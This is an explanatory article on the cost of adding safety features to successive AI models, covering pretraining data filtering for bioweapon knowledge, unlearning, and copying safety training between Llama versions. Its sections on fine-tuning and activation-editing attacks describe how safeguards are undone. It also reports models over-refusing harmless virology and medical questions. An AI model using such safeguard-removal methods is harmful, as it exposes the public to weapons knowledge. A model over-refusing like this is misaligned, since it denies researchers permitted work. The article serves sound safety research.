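# The cost of adding safety features to successive AI models built on shared infrastructure

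## What successive AI models share and what a safety feature costs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release these models in lines, so that GPT-5.5 follows GPT-5.4, and each release counts as a new generation, or version. For most generations, developers reuse weights, training data, tests or software from earlier models, because remaking all of it would be slow and expensive.

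A safety feature is anything a developer adds to make a model's harmful behaviour rarer or easier to catch, such as a filter on the training data or a second model that checks every request before the main one answers. When successive models share components, the developer pays for part of the work on a feature once and for the rest again with each release. However, a mistake in a shared component affects every model that contains it.

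### The four shared layers

Commercial developers publish little about how they build their models. The clearest view comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of development in *Olmo 3* and release the data, code, intermediate versions and finished weights.

Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, the main pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two much shorter stages followed, one on selected material such as mathematics and code, and the other on long documents. The result is called the base model. Training it to behave as an assistant mostly comes later, though the Olmo team included instruction examples and written-out reasoning in the second of these three stages.

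At this layer, a safety feature is a change to the training data. For example, the developer might remove documents on a dangerous subject or add documents that show the behavior it wants. Every model built on that base inherits the change, and revising it requires retraining the base.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, many of them written by earlier models. The Olmo team then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. During post-training, some models also learn to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

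Safety features in post-training include example refusals and graders that reward the model for following a written policy. Developers can reuse both after replacing the base model they were first made for. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later conduct, is a small example. It applied Olmo 3's post-training recipe, with some 2.1 million SFT examples, to differently pretrained models, leaving out only the reinforcement learning. The example files could be reused, but only testing can show whether they have the same effect on a new base model.

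Those tests form the next layer, the evaluation suite, which a developer runs on each model before and after release. Ettinger and colleagues built one suite to guide decisions about the base model and used another to compare their flagship, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with nine other models. A safety suite works the same way, with questions about dangerous abilities or situations that could lead a model to misbehave. A developer can reuse the questions as long as they stay hard and secret enough to be informative, but has to collect new answers from each model because the old ones describe the old model.

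The last part is the deployment stack, the software around a model in service. It includes the system prompts (standing instructions that precede each conversation), the routing that decides which model handles a request, the monitoring, the access rules, and often a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or responses and can block them. A probe is a small classifier that does a similar job with less compute by reading the model's internal activations instead of the text. A developer has to refit a probe when the model's weights change, while a classifier that works on text alone can in principle stay as it is.

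The same safety component can serve very different products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that checks outputs for image generation and the video model Sora 2 and is part of the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The company also trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies, and it treats the outer checks as an addition to that training rather than a replacement.

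Retrofitting a safety feature means adding it after a model has been trained or released. This is easiest in the deployment stack, where no weights have to change, and hardest in pretraining, as figures for Olmo 3 illustrate. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing used in the final training runs in GPU-hours, each equal to one graphics processor running for an hour. The shared base of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, including one early round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Turning that base into the Instruct model, which answers directly, took another 7,128. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the base cost about $2.2 million and the additional Instruct training about $14,000.

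The Think model, which reasons at length before answering, needed 96,561 GPU-hours of post-training on the same base. Nearly all of the difference came from reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Redoing a safety feature therefore takes much more compute if a developer must add it through reinforcement learning on a reasoning model than if the developer can teach it with a few more examples.

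### The cost of one feature over several generations

A simple formula brings these pieces together:

C = D + Σ (R + E + r·I)

The total cost of the feature, C, is the one-off development cost, D, plus the sum of R + E + r·I over the generations that carry the feature. D covers research, design and failed attempts. For each generation, R is the cost of retraining or refitting, E is the cost of retesting, and r·I is the running cost, where I is the developer's spending on inference (operating the model for its users) and r is the share of that spending the feature takes up.

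Take an invented example, in millions of dollars. Development costs 6. Each generation needs 1 for retraining and 2 for retesting. Inference costs 40 per generation and the feature takes 5% of it, which makes 2. Over three generations the bill looks like this, first with one shared design and then with a fresh build each time:

| | Shared design | Fresh build each time |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 6 | 18 |
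| Retraining | 3 | 3 |
| Retesting | 6 | 6 |
| Running | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 21 | 33 |

Sharing lowers the development cost by 12 and leaves the other costs unchanged. The case for sharing therefore depends on how large D is relative to the recurring costs.

There is some evidence that the development cost, D, is large. Morrison and colleagues attribute 82.2% of Olmo 3's 8.34 million GPU-hours, excluding the generation of training data, to development, meaning trial runs, failures and searches for good settings. In every post-training stage the share was above 91%, or at least ten hours of trials for each hour of the final run. They also cite Denain and Wu's estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up only 10–23% of research computing at three large AI companies. None of these figures isolates safety work, though, and some of the development they count belongs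 in R, because a developer repeats some of the trials for every new model.

The only public figure for the running cost comes from OpenAI, which reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That is the top of a range, and a share of a launch's total compute translates only roughly into r. Replacing 5% with 16% in the example raises the shared total from 21 to 34.2 and the unshared total from 33 to 46.2. The saving is still 12, but it falls from more than a third of the unshared total to about a quarter.

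A developer can also lower one term by raising another. A conventional safeguard classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples and is cheap to run, but when the policy changes, the developer has to collect new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner takes the written policy as an input each time it judges a piece of content, so OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. This lowers R and raises r. To limit the running cost, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs closer review. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than Safety Reasoner.

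Sharing can also raise costs, because a defect in the shared feature affects every model that uses it. Suppose that engineers find such a defect in the third generation, with all three models still in service. They must refit and retest each one, at a cost of 3 × (R + E) = 9. If the company had built the feature separately each time, a defect in one build would have cost 3. The shared defect therefore costs 6 more, and two of them would use up the entire saving of 12. This comparison slightly overstates the disadvantage of sharing, because separate teams often make the same mistake. However, it greatly understates the cost of a deep defect, because an R of 1 assumes a light refit. For a fault in the base weights of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 models, a full repair would mean repeating about 1.2 million GPU-hours of training.

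Adding a safety feature can also delay a model and reduce its capability. The formula leaves out both effects, though either can decide whether a company adds the feature at all. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Think model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, with some 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. Repeating post-training to add a feature would take a week or two, and going back to pretraining would take most of two months on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Commercial models are often bigger. The product also gets worse if a classifier blocks harmless chemistry questions or a check holds up every reply. To avoid holding up replies, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the reply instead of ahead of it.

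### Technical debt

Software engineers have long used the word "debt" for shortcuts that save work now but add work later. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), Ward Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. He wrote that a little debt speeds development, provided that the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt."

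Cunningham defended growing a program from a prototype, and he accepted the borrowing this involved. He likened planning everything before writing any code to paying in full up front. The danger he saw was never repaying the debt, which could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

Machine learning makes technical debt harder to see. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google to argue that quick wins in the field commonly lead to massive maintenance costs. In ordinary software, an engineer can isolate one part and change it without affecting the rest. A learned model mixes all its inputs, so changing one can shift the weight the model gives to every other. They named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied it to training settings and the choice of data as well.

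The principle is directly relevant to E. If a change made for safety can alter any other behaviour, the developer has to retest more than the safety feature and the parts of the new version it meant to change.

Several of their more specific warnings also fit the four layers. One is that a model can adapt to a faulty input signal, then get worse when somebody corrects the signal without notice. A grader can be such a signal, since a model trained against it may adapt to its errors. Another is the correction cascade, in which a team patches a model by training a small second model on its output, then patches the patch, until improving any one piece harms the whole. Stacked safeguards run that risk. A third warning is about undeclared consumers, their term for systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. A team becomes one when text written by another team's model ends up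 in its training data.

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience about prediction systems that look modest today, and they did not measure costs. Later work has mostly added detail to the catalogue of debts. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies, sorts the debts in them into 31 types, and links these to six safety hazards and twelve security weaknesses. It concludes that many of the debts stay latent and spread through tightly coupled pipelines. Counting types doesn't measure how often a debt occurs or what it costs to clear.

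### AI safety debt

Wallich and Douglas apply the debt metaphor to safety in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026). They define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps that have built up between a system's current safety approach and the one it needs. A model can have a lot of safety debt even if its code and data pipeline are clean.

Suppose a company screens the text of each reply its chatbot gives, which is adequate while the chatbot only produces replies. The company then turns the same model into an agent by giving it a browser and a payment account. The screening does not cover purchases, so the product now lacks a safeguard it needs. The principal is the cost of building and testing a monitor for actions. Interest accrues with each further version or tool the company releases on top of the old arrangement, because each makes the eventual repair larger.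 Exposure is the harm that could happen in the meantime.

The cost formula counts only the developer's costs, so it leaves out exposure. Wallich and Douglas argue that safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt because the harm falls largely on third parties. They add that capabilities and uses shift unpredictably, and that adversaries or AI systems themselves may exploit a gap. Developers may also be unable to close a safety gap on demand, because doing so can depend on solving an open scientific problem, whereas Cunningham's programmers knew how to do their rewrite.

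The proposed remedy is a register of debt cards. Each card records a safety claim, the evidence for it and the organisation's decision about it. In the invented case, the claim might be that the assistant won't help with fraud, and the evidence might be a set of tests on chat replies. The decision might be a manager's agreement to launch the agent before a monitor for actions exists. The next team to reuse the model can then see from the card that the evidence predates the payment account.

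Wallich and Douglas contend in their position paper that the debt is growing rapidly in the most advanced systems, but they report no measurements of that growth. A sceptic may well ask what use the idea of a debt is if nobody can measure it. They answer that the register handles uncertainty better than existing governance methods do, and that it prompts developers to assess in advance how their evidence will weaken over time. A card can record a gap of unknown size, along with the name of whoever accepted it. That is a fair reply as far as record-keeping goes, but a company that can afford only one of two repairs would still need at least rough values for D, R and E to choose between them.

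## Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

A language model learns most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, including whatever the training text contains about weapons. Pretraining data filtering removes such text before training starts. It depends on timing more than most safety features do. A filter costs little if the developer applies it before pretraining, but applying it to a finished model requires training that model again from the beginning. A developer who can't afford to retrain may turn to unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from the model.

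### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to build a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used a stand-in called WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that a bioweapons project would need but that is fairly harmless on its own. The test comes with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

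The filter starts with a keyword screen. According to EleutherAI's companion post, *Deep Ignorance*, a language model went through the papers and compiled a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary writing. A program then searched more than 400 million documents for those terms. Just over 90% contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. This step costs almost nothing because searching for fixed strings needs no graphics processors.

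The remaining documents go to a classifier, because keywords alone can't separate a paper on making a pathogen more infectious from a hospital leaflet about the same disease. The classifier is a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each flagged document, and the pipeline discards those that score above a threshold. A stricter developer can skip the classifier and discard every document with two or more blocked terms.

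Next, the developer makes up for the removed text so that the model still trains on the planned amount. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model for slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents. For a short final stage on selected material, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had passed, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Pretraining then runs as usual.

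The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their most compute-intensive filter, which used the classifier throughout, added 0.83% to the training compute. A version that used the classifier only in the final stage added 0.61%. By the team's breakdown, about 70% of the compute for the more intensive version went into building the classifier, mostly into generating example documents to train it. Running it over the data took the rest, roughly 0.25% of the training compute. A developer who filters the next base model for the same subject could therefore reuse the classifier and would mainly need compute to run it. In the cost formula, most of the filter's compute belongs to D, the one-off development cost. These compute figures do not include staff time.

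### What filtered models lose

O'Brien and colleagues first removed the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.0%, and the model with the 0.61% filter scored 34.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter halved the margin over chance. When the team scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 26.8%. Other abilities barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, went from 44.9% to 44.8%, and the average over four general tests rose slightly. Discarding everything the keywords flagged, in every stage, reduced the separate-answer score to 24.4% and lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

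These models were weak for their size and had no training as assistants, and a multiple-choice test is a crude measure of what someone could do with the knowledge. Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory method comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

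Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six kinds of classifier. The most accurate used the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they chose a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate. Filtering lowered the score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Anthropic calls this a 33% relative reduction because the model's margin over chance fell by a third.

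In one failed variant, the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on flagged documents, and the filtered model did slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that the artificial documents they used to rank the classifiers differed too much from real pretraining text. If so, a developer can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to pretrain at least a small model to find out whether the filter works. The cost of those trials also belongs in D, but the 0.83% excludes it.

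Both teams removed whole documents, which also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related subjects such as biology. A document classifier marked 18% of their corpus as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, and the filter missed medical passages in many other documents. They instead scored every token and ignored the model's errors on flagged tokens during training. A stronger version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

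With the stronger version, a model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, but it is uncertain whether that will continue. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very large models could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether bigger models need more extensive filtering as an unresolved question. Developers' reports don't settle it, because they often omit how much data the company removed and what the filtering cost.

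### Fine-tuning and text in the prompt

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, or fine-tune it, on data of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's original score. In earlier studies, safeguards that developers added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred fine-tuning steps.

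This attack is small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The authors accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They see obtaining good data as the bigger obstacle, noting that the makers of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

A later experiment gives a much lower figure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model of about one billion weights. The model then needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Token filtering raised this to 230,000. But O'Brien and colleagues scored exam answers from a larger model, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts journal papers, which may improve partly because the model learns their style. Still, the figure of 300 million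 tokens comes from one test and one set of models, so developers shouldn't treat it as a general safety margin.

Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens by adding active suppression to the filter. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to strengthen their filter by mixing false biology documents into the final training stage, but found no convincing benefit.

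Filtering pretraining data gives no protection when the information is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model with it. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics, largely stopped the models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences worked when the team fine-tuned a model and then supplied the text.

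### Unlearning as a retrofit

Unlearning starts from a finished model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights so that the activations in a middle layer move towards a random direction for text on the unwanted subject. It also trains the model to keep its activations the same for other text. The model then gives wrong or confused answers on the unwanted subject.

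Unlearning with RMU takes little compute. Rathi and Radford ran it for 1,000 steps and changed only three layers. Based on their settings, this used about 8 million tokens, compared with tens of billions for pretraining their largest model. The side effects vary by method. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested several methods on a model with 14 billion weights that scored 79.2% on WMDP-Bio. RMU cut this score to 22.9% and lowered the average on other subjects from 79.7% to 72.7%. Negative preference optimisation, which trains the model away from unwanted answers, cut the WMDP-Bio score only to 44.8% but lowered the average on other subjects to 50.3%.

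The larger problem is that the knowledge comes back easily. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with negative preference optimisation answered 26% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, which is about chance. Fine-tuning on 60 examples brought it back to 63%. A hardened version reached only 36% after the same fine-tuning, so the weakness can be partly repaired. However, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and found none that prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings.

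An attacker may not need relevant data to undo unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. In another test, researchers brought accuracy on the biology questions back to its original level by editing the model's activations without changing its weights. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had mainly blocked access to it.

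Some recovery figures overstate how much unlearned knowledge an attack restores. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that regained 17 points on the forgotten subject under a fine-tuning attack, while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. Unlearning had broken the model as a whole, and the fine-tuning partly repaired it.

Filtering has outperformed unlearning in direct comparisons, though not always by much. In Rathi and Radford's tests on models with 1.8 billion weights, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens for a model trained with the stronger token filter as for an unlearned model, but only 1.5 times as many for a model trained with ordinary document filtering.

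### The timing arithmetic

Suppose a pretraining run costs 100 and a filter adds 1%, slightly more than O'Brien and colleagues measured. The extra cost depends on when the developer decides to filter:

| Decision | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Filter before the run | 1 |
| Stop 40% of the way through and restart with a filter | 41 |
| Repeat a finished run only for the filter | 101 |
| Filter the next base model, which was due anyway | 1, plus the wait |

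In the second row, the developer discards computing worth 40 and pays 1 for the filter. Starting the filter at that point without restarting training would cost about 0.9, since the developer still has to build the whole classifier and saves only on running it. However, Rathi and Radford found that starting 40% of the way through training made their token filter roughly ten times less effective.

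In the Olmo 3 figures, the larger base model cost about $2.2 million. A 1% filter would cost about $22,000, and repeating the run with the filter would cost about $2.3 million. The new base would then need post-training again, which adds another 9% for the Instruct and Think models together. The true figure in the third row is therefore closer to 110 than to 101, before counting any retesting.

Waiting for the next base saves nearly all of that money, but the developer remains exposed to harm from models built on the old base until new ones replace them. Repeating the run makes sense only if preventing the harm likely to happen during the wait is worth about 100 units of computing. For closed models, a safeguard classifier in front of the existing model can reduce that harm in the meantime. For open-weight models, anyone who had downloaded the old weights would still have them even after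 a repeated run. EU guidance on models already on the market takes account of how burdensome retraining and unlearning can be.

Some developers have not yet added filters for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removed unnecessary personal data and sexual content from the pretraining text, but it leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future training. The current Beam model has already been pretrained, so adding those filters now would cost more than it would have before pretraining.

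### Models built on the same base

A developer pays for the filter once per base model, however many models it builds on that base. If five models share the base, the cost per model is a fifth of the total. Post-training mostly teaches a model how to use what it has already learned, so an assistant, a reasoning model and a coding model built on a filtered base all start without the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this indirectly by fine-tuning their filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the models' bioweapons scores did not rise.

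The benefit lasts only if later training data leaves the subject out too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points to Evo 2, a biological model whose developers excluded certain viral genomes from its training data. After researchers fine-tuned the model on those genomes, it improved at some dual-use tasks (those with both helpful and harmful applications). Text written by an older, unfiltered model could also reintroduce a filtered subject, so the developer has to screen the post-training data as well.

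If the base model is unfiltered, every later version starts with the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and refusal training or unlearning only suppresses it. The developer has to reapply and retest these safeguards for each version, and a customer's fine-tuning may undo them. In the Wikipedia test, circuit breaking on an unfiltered model quickly stopped working, even though the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own harmless documents could remove the safeguard without noticing.

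### The cost to defensive and scientific work

Much of the knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon also helps other people develop vaccines. Lee and colleagues object that filtering "permanently destroys content that may serve legitimate purposes", and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) warns that removing such content completely may take away too many of a model's abilities.

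Researchers who filtered pretraining data report that their models hardly got worse at anything else. EleutherAI thinks removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But specialists are the most likely to notice a loss, and the tests reveal little about how filtering affects them. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. Filtering seems likely to do some damage to neighbouring fields. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions by 0.44, compared with 0.03 on general questions.

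Lee and colleagues also argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has been trained on the dangerous material. They continued pretraining existing models with a special token in front of hazardous sentences, then trained the models to give the hazardous answer after that token and to refuse without it. The provider never inserts the token when the model is deployed. Their 14-billion-parameter model's score fell to 17.9% on WMDP-Bio and still averaged 74.2% on the other subjects. It refused 33 of 166 harmless virology questions, while a model with ordinary refusal training refused 97. The paper doesn't compare the method with a model pretrained on filtered data.

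Rathi and Radford's evidence points the other way. After refusal training, their models with the stronger token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. I don't think the two findings conflict, since refusing all medical questions is easier than separating hazardous virology from harmless virology. Their filtered models were poor at telling medical subfields apart, and a vaccine researcher would get little use from a model that refuses questions about the whole field.

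Proponents of filtering suggest giving such researchers separate access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use material for trusted users only, so that the model's ability to use supplied text becomes an advantage. Rathi and Radford would give the public a filtered version and vetted users a full one. They expect that a developer could make the full version fairly efficiently by training the filtered model on the missing material, without starting again from scratch. A third option is to confine the knowledge to a small part of the weights during training and delete that part from the public version.

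All three proposals assume that the provider controls access to the model and can tell which users to trust. With open weights, the provider can do neither. The token method also fails because it assumes that attackers never obtain the weights. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide before pretraining how much legitimate biology knowledge to give up.

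## Copying safety training from one Llama version to the next

Most safety training, unlike a pretraining filter, adjusts the weights of one finished base model. A replacement base model lacks those adjustments, so the developer normally has to teach it to refuse harmful requests from scratch. Several research groups have tried copying the adjustments to the new model instead.

New base models vary a lot in how much safety training they need. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 200 harmful requests. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 47.5% of them, and the post-trained version refused 96.0%. A base model from Alibaba's Qwen family already refused 97.5%, while one from Mistral's Ministral family refused 29.5%. Some developers may now include safety examples in the pretraining data, which would explain Qwen's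 high refusal rate.

### What carries over to a new base

A developer can reuse prompts, written policies and graders because they are separate from the model. Preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers, is less reusable. The worse answer in each pair often comes from the model being trained, and a new base model makes different mistakes. The developer can keep the prompts and the better answers but may want to collect new examples of worse answers.

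The learned weights don't carry over automatically to a new base model, because each weight's effect depends on billions of others that have changed. In the cost formula, the reusable material counts toward D and the new training run toward R.

### Adding a weight difference

The simplest way to avoid the new run is to work out what post-training did to the old weights and do the same to the new ones:

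d = (tuned old model) − (old base)

new model = new base + d

Here is the calculation for three invented weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.10 |
| Tuned old model | 0.58 | −0.25 | 1.10 |
| Difference d | +0.08 | −0.05 | 0 |
| New base | 0.47 | −0.12 | 1.30 |
| New model | 0.55 | −0.17 | 1.30 |

Copying the safety training takes one subtraction and one addition per weight and needs no training data. Both models must have the same number of weights in the same arrangement. The method also assumes that training the new base directly would have changed its weights in roughly the same way as training changed the old base's weights.

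That assumption can fail even for two networks of identical shape, because networks pretrained separately may carry out the same calculation in different places. Suppose weights 1 and 2 have swapped roles in the new base. Adding d then raises one weight by 0.08 when it should have fallen by 0.05. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) addresses this by reordering the parts of the old network to match the new one before adding d. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) filters out the unsuitable parts of d using the new model's gradients, which indicate how each weight should move to reduce errors.

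### Results on Llama 3.0 and 3.1

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried plain addition on the eight-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. They subtracted the Llama 3.0 base from Llama 3.0 Instruct, Meta's post-trained version, and added the result to the Llama 3.1 base. The scores are percentages:

| Test | 3.1 base | 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 3.1 Instruct | 3.0 Instruct |
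|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |

Without any further training, the new base became a usable assistant that followed instructions slightly better than Llama 3.1 Instruct. But on MMLU and both mathematics tests, it scored well below Llama 3.1 Instruct and within 1.5 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct, which suggests that copying the old post-training also copied its limits. In the reverse experiment, adding the 3.1 difference to the 3.0 base raised its MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%, which supports this interpretation.

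None of these scores measures safety, since a model could follow every instruction in IFEval and also comply with every harmful request. The 3.0 difference presumably includes the effect of whatever Meta did to make Llama 3.0 Instruct refuse harmful requests, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether the merged model refused any.

They also give no total for the computing saved. At Olmo 3's costs, skipping the final post-training run on the larger base would save about $14,000 for the Instruct model or $193,000 for the Think model, plus the cost of some of the earlier trial runs.

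A developer can also copy the difference first and then continue training. In tests on OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Allen Institute model, this usually scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning, and in fewer steps. Lin and colleagues also carried the accumulated difference from each version into the next, with more training at every stage. The last version scored 77.5% on GSM8K, compared with 75.6% without any copying.

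### When the transfer fails

To find the limits of the method, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples, then added the resulting weight changes from one checkpoint to another. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Adding the changes from a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier raised this to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from direct fine-tuning. Adding the changes from a checkpoint midway through the main pretraining stage lowered it to 17.3%.

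They conclude that transfer works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning that blending their weights in any proportion produces a model that works about as well as the originals. Stronger base models also gained more than weaker ones. The earliest checkpoint reached at most 19.0% with a copied difference, compared with 45.1% after its own fine-tuning.

Llama was probably an easy case, because the 3.0 and 3.1 bases scored within two points of each other on every test. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), which copies weight differences between variants of a model, says that reliably predicting which pairs will work is still an open question. It found that transfer was more reliable when the copied difference pointed in a similar direction to the difference that direct training produced. But checking this requires the direct training that the developer hoped to avoid.

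Copying training to a new model may also bring no benefit. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Turkish and Sinhala, then added each set of weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The Turkish score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, but the Sinhala score fell from 33.0% to 32.3% because the new model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned old one. Likewise, old safety training is worth copying only if it provides something the new model lacks.

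### Safety patches

Some researchers have tried to transfer safety behaviour itself. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) leave the model's weights unchanged and put a patch of 50 artificial tokens in front of every input. Each token is a string of numbers that corresponds to no actual word. They train these numbers so that the model imitates a safer reference model and prefers that model's answers to its own.

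The researchers fine-tuned three models on ordinary instruction data, after which the models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 harmful requests. With the patch, the figure fell to 0% for all three. This result needs confirmation, because the paper lists text-quality scores for each patched model and its reference model that are identical to four decimal places. That could be a reporting error, or both models may have given the same stock refusals. The researchers did not check how often the patched models refused harmless requests.

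Capability was measured only for a different set of patches, which reduce toxic language. The patch for Llama 3 8B cut the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 85.8% to 23.3% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 points. For Aya-23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, toxic output nearly disappeared, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

A patch for Llama 2 7B took 1.7 GPU-hours to train, compared with about 96 for the reference model. The reference model has to be trained first, so the method saves compute only when several patches use the same reference. Training one reference model and three patches takes about 101 GPU-hours, while training three models separately at the same rate would take 288. The reference model can also come from another family. A Llama 2 patch trained on Aya-23's answers reduced toxicity more than one trained on answers from a safer Llama 2.

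Arif and colleagues reuse only the reference answers and train a new patch for each model. The patch also makes every reply about 2.5% slower to compute. In the invented example from the first section, inference costs 40 per generation, so a 2.5% overhead adds 1, which is as much as the retraining that the patch replaces would cost.

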